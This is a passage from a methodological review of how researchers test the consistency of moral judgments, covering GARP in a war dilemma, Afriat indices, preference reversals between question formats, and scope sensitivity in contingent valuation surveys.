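This person would kill all the threatened civilians when each death saves two soldiers, but only half of them when each death saves three or four.

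Steps 2 and 4 assume that more of either good is better. Only this assumption connects the two choices, because the scenarios have no option in common. Guzmán and colleagues point out that such a test always needs some assumption about what people value. Otherwise a participant could defend any answers by saying that all the outcomes are equally right. But the assumption can be wrong. Someone who wants civilians and soldiers to die in equal numbers might not think that saving more soldiers is always better, and the test could then misclassify a principled view as inconsistent.

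The assumption that more is better suits lives saved more than survey answers, since a higher number on a survey scale is not always a better answer. For this reason, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, which applies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to language models' answers to moral questions, uses a method that permits negative prices.

The result can also depend on how researchers describe the outcomes. Participants in the war study saw numbers of deaths, which the researchers converted into lives spared and saved. Suppose someone in Scenario 1 accepts the deaths of 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers rather than 6 million soldiers. In Scenario 2, the same person accepts the deaths of 7 million soldiers rather than 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. Counted in deaths, these choices are contradictory, because the person prefers the mixed outcome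 to the deaths of 6 million soldiers but prefers the deaths of 7 million soldiers to the mixed outcome. After conversion, the choices are (2, 2) and (2, 0), which pass the test.

### How people did in the war dilemma

Guzmán and colleagues analysed answers from 1,745 American adults recruited online. Each participant judged 21 scenarios in a baseline frame, in which the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. They also judged the same scenarios in one of two other frames, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. The scenarios offered between two and seven options, and the number of soldiers saved per civilian ranged from 1.17 to 7.

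The share of participants who never violated GARP was 71% in the baseline frame and 77% and 78% in the other two. To show that such consistency was hard to achieve, the researchers simulated several kinds of participant. One kind chose at random. Another responded to incentives but had no ranking of its own, because the simulation answered each scenario by copying a randomly chosen real participant. Like real participants on average, these agents saved more soldiers when each civilian death saved more, but their 21 answers came from up to 21 different people.

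| Baseline frame | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random responders | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Agents that only respond to incentives | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent agents with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Agents with extreme views who compromise by mistake | 39% | 62% | 3 |

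Guzmán and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 + n violations for a contradictory chain of n options, so the number of violations can exceed the number of mistakes. For example, the conflict between (0, 6) and (1, 3) involves four options, so two choices produce ten violations. The maximum over all 21 scenarios is 152 violations.

The one-mistake benchmark allows for human slips. The researchers took participants who had no violations and changed one of their 21 answers at random. Of the altered sets of answers, 39% still had no violations, so the test missed the mistake in those cases.

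Real participants did better than these agents, which seems to imply that most of them made less than one mistake in 21 answers, an error rate below 5%. On the controversial kidney items, by contrast, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. The comparison with the agents probably makes the participants look more consistent than they were, because someone who wavers is likely to do so between neighbouring options, such as sparing 2 or 3 million civilians, and this should cause fewer violations than a random jump along the line. The participants' real error rate is unknown because Guzmán and colleagues did not repeat any scenario within a frame.

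### Extreme answers and compromises

Someone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times can never violate GARP. Always sparing every civilian fits a ranking that puts civilians first and uses soldiers only to break ties, and always saving every soldier fits the opposite ranking. Participants who answer either way get a perfect score even if they never read the numbers. Of the 1,745 participants, 367 gave the same extreme answer throughout both frames. In a before-and-after study, a chatbot that persuaded a hesitant participant to spare all civilians in every case would raise that person's score to the maximum.

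Participants can also switch between extremes without contradicting themselves. Someone who values one civilian as much as three soldiers should kill no civilians when each civilian death saves fewer than three soldiers, and all the civilians when each death saves more than three. In the baseline frame, 53% of participants who switched between extremes had no consistency violations.

Guzmán and colleagues therefore analysed separately the people who compromised, that is, who chose at least one intermediate option. They made up 71% of participants, counting both frames. Few can have compromised by accident, since 85% of those who did so in a frame did so at least three times in that frame. In the baseline frame, 59% of those who compromised had no violations. This is the fairest headline figure for the study, because these participants could easily have contradicted themselves.

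The last row of the table above shows results for simulated agents that hold consistent extreme views and choose compromises only by mistake. The researchers gave these agents the same distribution of compromises as real participants. Only 62% of the agents had seven or fewer violations, compared with 92% of the people who compromised. The gap was wider at six or seven compromises, where random answers produce the most violations. In that range, 90% of people had seven or fewer violations, compared with 27% of the agents.

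### Changes that should follow from consent

GARP applies within each frame, because a participant may have good reasons to rank outcomes differently when the soldiers are volunteers. Pooling the frames could make those different rankings look like contradictions. *For Love or Reward?*, an experiment on giving money to parents and strangers, found only small GARP violations when it treated the two kinds of giving as separate goods, but much more severe ones when it pooled the choices.

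Guzmán and colleagues used a separate coherence check to test whether answers also changed sensibly between frames. They assumed that people should bear at least as much of the harm when they took part in the war willingly as when they were unwilling. A participant violates coherence in a scenario by sparing more civilians when the civilians supported the war than when they opposed it, or by saving more soldiers when the soldiers volunteered than when they were conscripted.

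Of all participants, 69% never violated coherence, compared with less than 1% of the agents that only responded to incentives. Excluding people who always gave the same extreme answer, and so passed this check automatically, lowers the participants' figure to 62%. A participant who ignores consent altogether can also pass, because the check allows equal treatment.

Unlike GARP, the coherence check assumes a particular moral view. Someone who saves more volunteers because they think volunteers deserve special gratitude would fail it, even though their position is consistent. But most participants seemed to share the researchers' view. A utility function fitted to the average answers gave civilians 49% of the weight when the civilians had supported the war, 61% when neither group was willing, and 80% when the soldiers had volunteered.

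### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues also proposed that the mind has a "moral trade-off system" that unconsciously weighs conflicting values and selects the available option that feels most right. They were arguing mainly against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional response against causing harm competes with deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, calls it perhaps the most influential theory from research on sacrificial dilemmas. Cushman and Greene had suggested in 2012 that the emotional response is an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against other values. If so, killing only some of the civilians should never feel right, because it breaks the prohibition on causing harm without saving the most lives.

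In a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny...* (2023), Greene objected that dual-process theory allows people to make compromises and respond to incentives. Greene also cited earlier work on how emotional aversion and calculation might combine in one judgment.

*Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) argued that Greene had not addressed the team's central finding that people's compromises were consistent with one another, not merely that people compromised. Responding to incentives could not explain this consistency, since agents that responded to incentives had a median of 45 violations. In the team's view, the work on combined judgments did not explain it either, because that work tested only extreme options and described no process that would reliably find the best compromise.

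The frequency of compromises is good evidence that most participants don't hold an absolute prohibition, whatever their GARP scores. The scores also show that most people's answers fit a ranking, but many different mental processes could produce such answers. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) found in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* that the food choices of this worm, which has 302 neurons, satisfy GARP. They stress that passing the test neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning.

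Guzmán and colleagues argue that deliberate reasoning could not have produced consistent compromises, because participants would have had to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. This is true of someone who checks each new answer against all the earlier ones, but a person can also choose a principle at the start and apply it to each scenario without remembering any previous answer. In a gambling experiment reported in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019), one participant spent equal amounts on two possible prizes whatever their prices, a simple habit that matches a standard utility function.

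Compromises that respect GARP do not prove that a person weighed the lives at stake. Guzmán and colleagues write that no inflexible rule can produce such compromises, but one can in their own scenarios. Suppose someone always picks the middle option or, when there are two, the one that saves more soldiers. This person compromises in all 15 scenarios that allow it and never violates GARP, because the choices always maximize (c + 0.01)(s + 0.01), where c is civilians spared and s is soldiers saved, in millions. Most participants did not follow this rule, since those who compromised chose an intermediate option only 58% of the time when one was available.

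### Afriat's index and other graded scores

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish slight contradictions from serious ones. Economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures their severity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full consistency. To calculate it, the researcher shrinks every budget by the same proportion. A choice then counts as evidence of a preference only over options that fall within the smaller budget, so contradictions disappear as the budgets shrink. The index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which no contradictions remain.

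The two conflicting choices in the war dilemma provide an example, using the exact point (1, 3.5) instead of the rounded (1, 3). In Scenario 1, sparing one civilian means giving up two soldiers, so every option on the line is worth 6 million soldiers. At that rate, (1, 3.5) is worth 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 million, or 92% of the budget. In Scenario 2, sparing a civilian means giving up 3.5 soldiers and the budget is 7 million, so (0, 6) is worth 6 million, or 86%. Shrinking both budgets to just under 92% removes the contradiction, because the choice in Scenario 1 no longer reveals a preference for (0, 6) over (1, 3.5). The index is therefore about 0.92.

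Economists interpret a shortfall from full consistency as waste. A person with a shortfall of about 8% chose as if they were willing to lose that share of what was at stake. Some studies report the shortfall itself, so 0 means full consistency.

The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest group of a person's choices that contains no contradiction, which shows how many choices a researcher would have to drop to make the rest consistent. *For Love or Reward?* used the money pump index, which measures how much money a trader could extract from someone by exploiting their contradictions. In that study, dropping one choice per person would have made most of the people who violated GARP consistent.

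None of these scores is very reliable for individuals. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) had 148 people make 40 choices about sharing money with their best friend, and then make them again. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and near 0 if the scores are unrelated. It was between 0.43 and 0.52 for Afriat's index, depending on how the screen displayed the options, and between 0.34 and 0.64 for the Houtman-Maks index. By the standard they adopted, good reliability starts at 0.75.

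Nitsch and colleagues attribute this mainly to small differences between people rather than large measurement errors. The same effect probably lowered the retest correlation for the surgeon dilemma. Another weakness of Afriat's index is that it depends only on a person's most severe violation. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between people's Afriat scores on two sets of choices. The correlation was 0.30 for the Houtman-Maks index, which a single bad choice affects less. Such scores may show that a group is far more consistent than chance, but they are a poor basis for deciding which participants became more consistent after talking to a chatbot.

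### How demanding the test is

Some sets of options cannot produce a violation. Suppose a researcher presents Scenario 1 and a smaller version with the options (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4). In both, sparing one more civilian means sparing two fewer soldiers, so the budget lines are parallel. Every option in Scenario 1 lies outside the smaller budget, so no choice from the smaller set can reveal a preference for one of its options over any in Scenario 1, and even someone answering at random would pass.

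Contradictions become possible when the lines cross, because each line then includes options that lie inside the other. The lines for Scenarios 1 and 2 cross, but only two of the 12 possible combinations of answers are contradictory: (0, 6) with (1, 3), and (0, 6) with (2, 0). A random responder would therefore pass this two-item test 83% of the time. With 21 scenarios, many more pairs of lines cross, and almost every random responder fails.

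The power of a consistency test is the share of random responders who fail it. Nitsch and colleagues simulated participants by drawing answers at random from those of real people, and found a power of 91.8% with 20 choices and over 99.9% with 40. A high pass rate is weak evidence of consistency if the power is low, so studies need to report both.

People whose choices are nearly consistent can still fail a very demanding test. Kurtz-David and colleagues gave 33 people 108 choices between gambles, and none of them satisfied GARP. But their median Afriat index was 0.96, compared with 0.48 for simulated random choosers, and their median number of violations was 59, compared with about 4,570. Most participants in the war study passed, but they were not necessarily more consistent. They had a fifth as many chances to contradict themselves, and they chose from a few rounded options instead of any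 point on a line.

A before-and-after study therefore needs equally demanding option sets in both sessions. If the lines cross less often in the second session, participants will have fewer violations without choosing more consistently.

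## Preference reversals between ways of asking

A participant's choices can all follow one ranking, yet their answers can imply a different ranking when a researcher asks in another way. Suppose Patient A would gain 10 years of life from a kidney and has a dependent, while Patient B would gain 20 years and has none. When asked to choose, a participant gives the kidney to A. Two weeks later, the researcher asks how many years B would have to gain for the two claims to be equally strong, and the participant answers 15. Since B would gain 20, this answer implies that B has the stronger claim.

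Psychologists call it a preference reversal when people rank two options differently depending on how they are asked. Such reversals violate procedure invariance, the principle that the ranking should not depend on whether people choose between the options, rate, match or price them, or see them together or apart. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* (Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) describes procedure invariance as a core assumption of standard economic theory. Framing effects, by contrast, arise when the wording changes within a single format.

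### From bets to moral dilemmas

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated preference reversals around 1970 with pairs of bets. One bet offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or a flawed method explained the result, but the reversals persisted when they repeated the experiment with real money in 1979.

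Christopher Hsee later compared separate evaluation, in which each participant sees one option, with joint evaluation, in which each participant sees both side by side. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes an example in which people priced servings of ice cream. Those who saw only 7 ounces overfilling a small cup offered more than those who saw only 8 ounces in a cup that was too big, but people who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces. Hsee's explanation is that some features, such as how full a cup is, are easy to evaluate alone, while others are hard to evaluate without a comparison.

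*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, that looked for the same patterns in moral judgment and found three reversals. All three concern two ways of killing one person to save others. The direct killing is extremely violent but saves many lives, while the indirect killing works through an intervening mechanism and saves only a few. The direct killing therefore has the better outcome but is the more repellent act.

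In one study reported in the poster *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), 305 people rated how right or wrong it was to kill to save others in six scenarios. In one version of each scenario, direct killing saved 100 lives; in the other, indirect killing saved five. When people saw only one version of each scenario, direct killing got an average rating of 0.13 and indirect killing 1.32, where higher means more right. When people saw both versions on the same page, the averages were 0.59 for direct killing and 0.50 for indirect killing.

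The ranking of the two acts reversed, but people who saw both rated them almost equally. The significance test that Landy and colleagues used shows that the gap between the acts changed, not that people who saw both reliably preferred direct killing. The safer conclusion is that a clear preference for the indirect act disappeared. The 2024 article reports the same reversal in a study where each participant judged the acts both separately and together, so the reversal does not depend on comparing different groups of people.

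The other two reversals were between matching and the two more common formats, choice and rating. In the matching task, the researchers left out one of the two numbers of lives, and participants filled it in to make the acts equally right. For example, participants might say how many people direct killing would have to save to be as right as indirect killing that saves five. An answer of 40 implies that direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect killing, while an answer of 500 implies that it is less right.

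| Participants | Direct killing more right, by choice or rating | Direct killing more right, by matching |
|---|---|---|
| 97 people, each given choice or matching | 60% (choice) | 92% |
| 93 people, each given rating or matching | 53% (rating) | 93% |
| 134 students, each tested twice | 53% (choice or rating) | 86% |

The percentages are average shares of scenarios. The students in the last row attended two laboratory sessions about two weeks apart, doing the matching task in one and either choice or rating in the other. Choice and rating gave nearly the same result (54% and 52%).

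Direct killing was ahead in both formats in every row, so the reversals occurred in individual answers, not in the average. For the students, whose shares were 53% and 86%, the ranking must have changed in between 33% and 61% of scenarios, ignoring ties.

The result extends beyond trolley-like killings and the word "right". Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, asked 115 people how strongly they believed that the same acts were forbidden, permissible or required, and again found different preferences in matching than in choice and rating. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, used pairs of programmes for treating a fictitious cancer, in which one programme saved more patients and the other relieved a painful or distressing symptom. Participants favoured the programme that saved more patients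 in 85% of pairs when matching and 60% when choosing or rating.

### Scoring reversals for one person

Random errors also cause reversals, but if they are equally common in both formats, those reversals should go in each direction about equally often. So, as with valence frames, the difference between the number of reversals in each direction is better evidence of an effect of format than the total number of reversals.

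Suppose two people each judge 20 pairs of treatment programmes, first by choice and later by matching:

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking in both formats | 12 | 12 |
| Chose symptom relief, but matching favoured survival | 4 | 8 |
| Chose survival, but matching favoured symptom relief | 4 | 0 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Asymmetry | 0 | +8 |

Participants 1 and 2 have the same reversal rate, but only Participant 2's answers suggest an effect of format. If the two directions were equally likely, all eight of Participant 2's reversals would go in the observed direction once in 256 times. Participant 1 may be careless, or may find the programmes almost equally good.

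Lemli and Landy had 138 students judge nine pairs in two sessions at least 13 days apart. They scored a reversal in the predicted direction as +1 and an opposite one as −1, so each student's score could range from −9 to +9. Averaged over the nine pairs, about 29% of answers reversed in the predicted direction and 17% in the opposite direction. Nearly half of the answers therefore reversed, but the net shift was only about 12 percentage points.

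The score is too imprecise to identify which individuals are susceptible. Those averages amount to about four reversals per person, and four random reversals will all go in the predicted direction one time in 16. A person's choices also limit how high their score can be. Someone who chooses survival in all nine pairs cannot reverse in the predicted direction, so their score can only be zero or negative.

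Unequal error rates can create an asymmetry even if preferences never change. Let p be the share of pairs on which a person really favours survival. The expected asymmetry, as a share of all pairs, is

(2p − 1) × (error rate in choice − error rate in matching).

If p is 80% and the person errs on 20% of choices but only 5% of matching answers, 16% of pairs will reverse in the predicted direction and 7% in the opposite one. Researchers can check for such a difference in error rates by repeating some items within each format.

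Errors alone are unlikely to explain the published results. They move the share of answers favouring an option towards 50%, but never past it. In Lemli and Landy's two-session study, the students favoured survival in 59% of pairs when matching and 44% when choosing or rating, which are on opposite sides of 50%. In the killing scenarios both shares were above 50%, so errors could explain the difference, but only if the students erred on about 46% of their choices and ratings, which is close to answering at random.

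### Why rankings reverse

One explanation is that people often have no ranking until someone asks for one. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people form many of their preferences during the task, and Landy and colleagues extend this to moral judgments. Choice and rating may encourage shortcuts, such as rejecting whichever option has the most disturbing feature, whereas matching makes people work out how much of one good would compensate for another.

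The medical data fit this view. The students' rankings agreed across formats in about 55% of pairs. Given how often they favoured survival in each format, about 49% would have agreed by chance, so the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.1. But Lemli and Landy did not repeat any format. If the students would have agreed with themselves almost as rarely when answering in the same format twice, then most of the disagreement came from noise or from choices between options they valued about equally, and the change of format added little.

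Students who said they relied on their intuition had somewhat more reversals in the predicted direction, with a correlation of 0.24 for the killing scenarios and 0.18 for the treatments. Lemli and Landy describe the second result as a replication, but the students judged both sets of items in the same laboratory sessions, so it is not independent evidence. Analytic thinking predicted fewer reversals for the treatments but not for the killings.

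Hsee offers a less radical explanation, that people may have stable priorities but lack the information to apply them when they see one option alone. A treatment that saves 84% of patients is hard to judge without knowing what other treatments achieve. In another of Lemli and Landy's experiments, participants rated the programmes about equally when they saw them one at a time, but rated the more effective ones higher when they saw them in pairs. Hsee's explanation can account for differences between separate and joint evaluation, but not for those between choice and matching, since participants see the two options together in both tasks.

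People may also be answering a different moral question in each format. A shopper can consistently say that one watch is worth more but that they would rather own another. Lemli and Landy reply that this explanation does not work for moral judgments. If someone thinks a painful treatment must save a certain share of patients to be justified, they cannot consistently prefer it when it saves a smaller share.

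That reply is more convincing for treatments than for killings. The matching task assumes that some number of lives would make the two acts equally right, and its wording suggests this to participants. A participant who thinks no number could justify killing someone with extreme violence has no accurate answer and can only type an enormous number. The same problem affects another study on the 2023 poster, which covered only direct killing. Participants asked whether it was right to kill one person to save 50 said yes in an average of 4.0 of six scenarios. Others, asked for the smallest number of lives that would make it right, gave answers of 50 or fewer in an average of 5.6.

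Matching could favour the option that saves more lives simply because participants answer in lives, just as pricing a bet in dollars may have drawn attention to the large prize. *More Utilitarian or Less Deontological?* (2026) compared dilemmas in which moral rules and the number of lives favour the same option with dilemmas in which they conflict, to estimate separately how much each influenced people. Matching increased the influence of the number of lives but did not change that of rules.

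The researchers attribute this to deeper reflection, but extra attention to numbers could produce the same result. A better test would have participants match on the other feature, such as by stating how severe a symptom would have to be to make the two options equal. Lemli and Landy acknowledge that their items always gave survival as a number and suffering in words, and suggest expressing both as numbers.

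### Attention to rules and to consequences

Bartels offers an explanation for such changes that doesn't assume people lack moral commitments. In Bartels's studies, students judged the decisions of government officials. In one scenario, a disease will kill 600 children unless an official approves a vaccine that will kill 480. One official refuses to kill any children with the vaccine, and all 600 die. Another approves it after calculating the deaths.

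Bartels also asked participants which kinds of harm they considered unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits", a commitment psychologists call a protected value. In separate evaluation, average approval of officials who acted was 5.39 on an eight-point scale when participants had no protected value at stake and 4.30 when they did. Approval of officials who did nothing was similar in both cases (4.17 and 4.07). Participants with a protected value at stake therefore showed little preference for the official who saved more.

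About two months later, 32 of the original 48 students judged both officials side by side and clearly favoured the one who acted, whether or not they had a protected value at stake. Bartels concludes that people who care about something may care both about not harming it and about how much of it survives, and that the task influences which concern gets more attention. In earlier research by Bartels and Douglas Medin, people with protected values appeared more focused on consequences than people without them when the questions emphasized the losses that an action would prevent.

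The change between Bartels's two studies may also be due to their order, because joint evaluation always came second. The students had already judged the same problems and could have changed their views in the meantime. A study that assigned half its participants to joint evaluation first would separate the effect of order from that of joint evaluation.

### Which format should count

The case for joint evaluation is that comparing options can help people make better use of considerations they endorse. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, cite a hiring experiment in which employers who saw one candidate at a time favoured men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones, while employers who compared candidates directly chose by performance. Few of the employers in the first group would defend their judgments. Joint evaluation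 also helps people treat equivalent cases alike, as the side-by-side groups in *Fallible but improvable* did.

But joint evaluation can also suppress distinctions that people have good reason to make. Barak-Corren and colleagues gave 300 people versions of the trolley problem. In one, the participant could divert a boxcar onto a side track, killing one worker and saving three. In the other, they could open a trapdoor and drop a man in front of the boxcar, killing him and saving five. When each case appeared alone, 75.5% would divert the boxcar and 41% would drop the man. A third group saw both emergencies and could use only one switch. In this group, 45% chose to drop the man, 18% chose to divert the boxcar and 37% did nothing.

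The answers to the separate cases imply that at least 34.5% of people would divert the boxcar but refuse to drop the man. If they had kept to this view, they would have chosen to divert in the joint case, but only 18% did. Many philosophers defend the distinction these people made between using someone's death as a means and causing it as a side effect. Barak-Corren and colleagues argue that this distinction has less influence in joint evaluation because few people can put it into words. People turn to simpler principles, and may split into those who always accept harm for a greater benefit and those who never do.

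The comparison is imperfect because, in the joint case, diverting the boxcar also meant leaving five people to die whom the participant could have saved, so some participants may have been responding to a new situation. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that a judgment is better because the person can explain it more easily.

The effect of joint evaluation also varies between people. Lombrozo (2009) measured the general moral commitments of 336 people and presented trolley problems side by side. This made answers more similar only among those who judged acts by their consequences. The set of options can also affect choices. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports attraction effects in ethical decisions, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. A participant may therefore rank A and B differently when C is also shown.

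Neither joint nor separate evaluation is authoritative in general. Joint evaluation suits a study meant to guide a committee that compares funding programmes, because the committee will see the alternatives too. It is less suitable for predicting how a doctor will judge a single treatment, though the doctor's judgment might improve with a comparison. If the two formats give different results and the researcher reports only one, the choice of format partly determines which values the participants appear to hold. Lemli and Landy note that administrators could choose a format deliberately, showing treatments together to emphasize survival or one at a time to emphasize suffering.

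### Low reversal rates that mean little

A study that uses only one format cannot find reversals between formats. The repeated studies of kidney allocation used only pairwise choices, so participants' stable answers do not show that they would have ranked the patients the same way in a matching task.

A study can also miss reversals if it uses two formats close together. A participant who remembers choosing Patient A can work out which number of years would fit that choice and enter it without thinking about the patients again. Lemli and Landy separated their sessions by at least 13 days to reduce the pressure to be consistent, and they expect reversals to be less common when the tasks come in quick succession. A chatbot that reminds people of their earlier choices before a matching task could lower the reversal rate in the same way, without helping them decide what they value. With a long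 gap, however, more people will change their minds for reasons unrelated to the format.

Researchers can also reduce reversals by making the formats more alike. Neumann-Böhme and colleagues tested choice lists, which replace a request for a single amount with a guided series of choices. If the resulting amounts agree better with people's choices, that may be because both tasks now ask for choices.

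In matching, simple habits such as copying the visible number produce an apparent preference. Suppose direct killing saves 100 lives and the other option saves five. If the researcher leaves out the 100 and a participant copies the five, the scoring rule counts this as a preference for direct killing, because 100 is more than five. If the researcher leaves out the five and the participant copies the 100, the result is the same. Someone who always copies the visible number will appear to favour saving more lives in every scenario. They may sincerely believe that only the number of deaths matters, or they may want to finish the task quickly.

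The treatment of ties also affects the score. Participants can easily give two programmes the same rating, but a forced choice does not allow a tie, and in matching they would have to give the exact number by chance. Lemli and Landy excluded ties, as earlier studies of consumers did. Under this rule, a participant who rates most programmes as equal is scored on only the few remaining pairs, and one who rates all of them as equal has no reversals.

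## Scope sensitivity

In a test of scope sensitivity, the researcher varies the amount at stake, such as the number of patients a programme would treat, and checks whether the participant's valuation varies too. An unchanged answer counts against the participant, whereas in retests, rewordings and changes of format a changed answer does. Someone who would pay $50 to treat one patient and $50 to treat a hundred gives stable answers but seems to have ignored the number of patients.

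Most of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price, such as the survival of wild birds.

### Scope elasticity

The most informative score is an elasticity, which compares the relative change in the valuation with the relative change in the quantity. If a participant gives valuations V1 and V2 to quantities Q1 and Q2,

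elasticity = ln(V2/V1) / ln(Q2/Q1).

For a participant who would pay $50 to treat one patient, different elasticities imply these payments for treating 100:

| Elasticity | Payment for 100 patients |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50 |
| 0.02 | $55 |
| 0.1 | $79 |
| 0.5 | $500 |
| 1 | $5,000 |

An elasticity of 1 means that the valuation rises in strict proportion to the quantity. A valuation that rises by 10% when the quantity rises a hundredfold has an elasticity of ln(1.1)/ln(100), or 0.02. A negative elasticity means that the participant values the larger quantity less.

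Answers unrelated to the quantity have an average elasticity of 0, so 0 is the chance benchmark. Checking only whether valuations rise with quantity is a weaker test, because someone who names three different sums at random for three quantities will put them in the right order one time in six.

An elasticity calculated from two answers is much more precise when the quantities are far apart. Suppose the logarithm of a participant's answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a repeated answer is often two-thirds higher or 40% lower than their usual one. The standard error of the elasticity is then 0.5√2 / ln(Q2/Q1). If the second quantity is double the first, this is about 1, which is too large to distinguish answers proportional to the quantity from answers that ignore it. If the second quantity is 100 times the first, the standard error is 0.15.

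Answers of $0 cause a different problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers can avoid it by calculating the elasticity from group averages, but a few very large answers can then determine the result.

### Tests between groups, within one person and by adding up

In a between-group test, each participant values one quantity and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-person test, each participant values several quantities. Within-person tests need fewer people, and *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) points out that participants almost always pass them. Critics reply that people who see several quantities try to look consistent and simply name a higher sum for a larger quantity.

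Carson's counterexample is a survey in which participants valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake, California. They valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but the third much less. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's mineral towers and displaced some species. Participants who were simply paying more for more water would not have made this distinction.

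Between-group tests avoid the pressure to look consistent, but they are demanding because someone who sees only one number may not know whether 2,000 birds is a lot. This is the difficulty with separate evaluation discussed earlier. In a foreword to *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), the economist Kevin Boyle similarly points out that participants in a between-group test cannot compare the alternatives as shoppers can before they buy.

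An adding-up test compares the value of a whole with the sum of its successive parts. Suppose one group would pay $60 for a programme that treats ten patients, and another would pay $70 for one that treats 20. The elasticity is only 0.22. A third group learns that the first ten patients will receive treatment anyway and says what it would pay to treat ten more. If the answer is $10, the parts add up to the whole, and the low elasticity reflects a consistent view that the second ten patients add less. If the answer is $55, the parts add up to $115 instead of $70, so diminishing value cannot explain the low elasticity.

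This test is fair only if people value the second part after the first, because two programmes that each seem worth $60 alone may reasonably be worth less than $120 together if one makes the other less necessary. The third group also has more left to spend because it has not paid $60 for the first ten patients, which slightly complicates the comparison.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argue that surveys need adding-up tests to be credible, because there are no market prices to check the answers against. They knew of no survey that had passed one. Carson objects that such tests rely on strong assumptions about what people want. Diamond's test for a study of birds, for example, assumes people are indifferent between saving birds from oil and adding the same number to the population in another way.

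### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known failure of a scope test followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to use a survey to estimate the damage, including the loss to people who would never visit the coast, and paid for experiments to test whether such surveys are accurate.

Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in two malls about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds with wire nets would prevent the deaths but raise the price of oil products. The shoppers stated the most their household would agree to pay each year. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds and its description as a share of the region's 8.5 million birds.

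| Deaths prevented per year | Described as | Participants | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The elasticity between the smallest and largest numbers is 0.02 for the means and 0 for the medians. Individual answers varied so widely that these means are consistent with a true elasticity of up to about 0.1, but not with strict proportionality. Exxon stood to gain if the survey failed, but Desvousges later recalled expecting it to pass. A second experiment, which compared protection against small oil spills with protection against all spills, gave similar results.

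Answers like these could still be consistent on a retest. Desvousges and colleagues cite a survey about Mono Lake in which the amounts people named correlated at about 0.70 over nine months. A person who always offers $25 to help wildlife answers reliably, but the $25 does not measure the value of any particular number of birds.

Carson notes that a few very large answers distorted the means. When Carson analysed averages that left out the extremes, payments rose significantly with the percentage of birds saved. But the elasticity was still only about 0.07, and Carson accepts that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity. The percentages in the questionnaire may have contributed, because a reader who sees "much less than 1%" and another who sees "about 2%" may both conclude that the programme would save very few of the birds.

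### Embedding

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had raised the problem before the oil spill, reporting that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to protect the fish in one small district's lakes. Carson replies that Kahneman published no statistical test and that the graph shows a difference of about 50%. That difference is not slight, but the elasticity could still be low. It would be 0.09 if the province had 100 times as many lakes as the district.

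Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, then tested a different kind of part and whole. In a short telephone survey, each group began with a different good and then said how much of that sum should go to narrower goods within it. Carson reproduces the mean answers:

| Good | Began with environmental services (66 people) | Began with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Began with rescue equipment (74 people) |
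|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People valued rescue equipment at $123 when asked about it first and at $14 when asked about it as part of a larger package. Kahneman and Knetsch called this embedding and concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which is much the same whether the cause is large or small.

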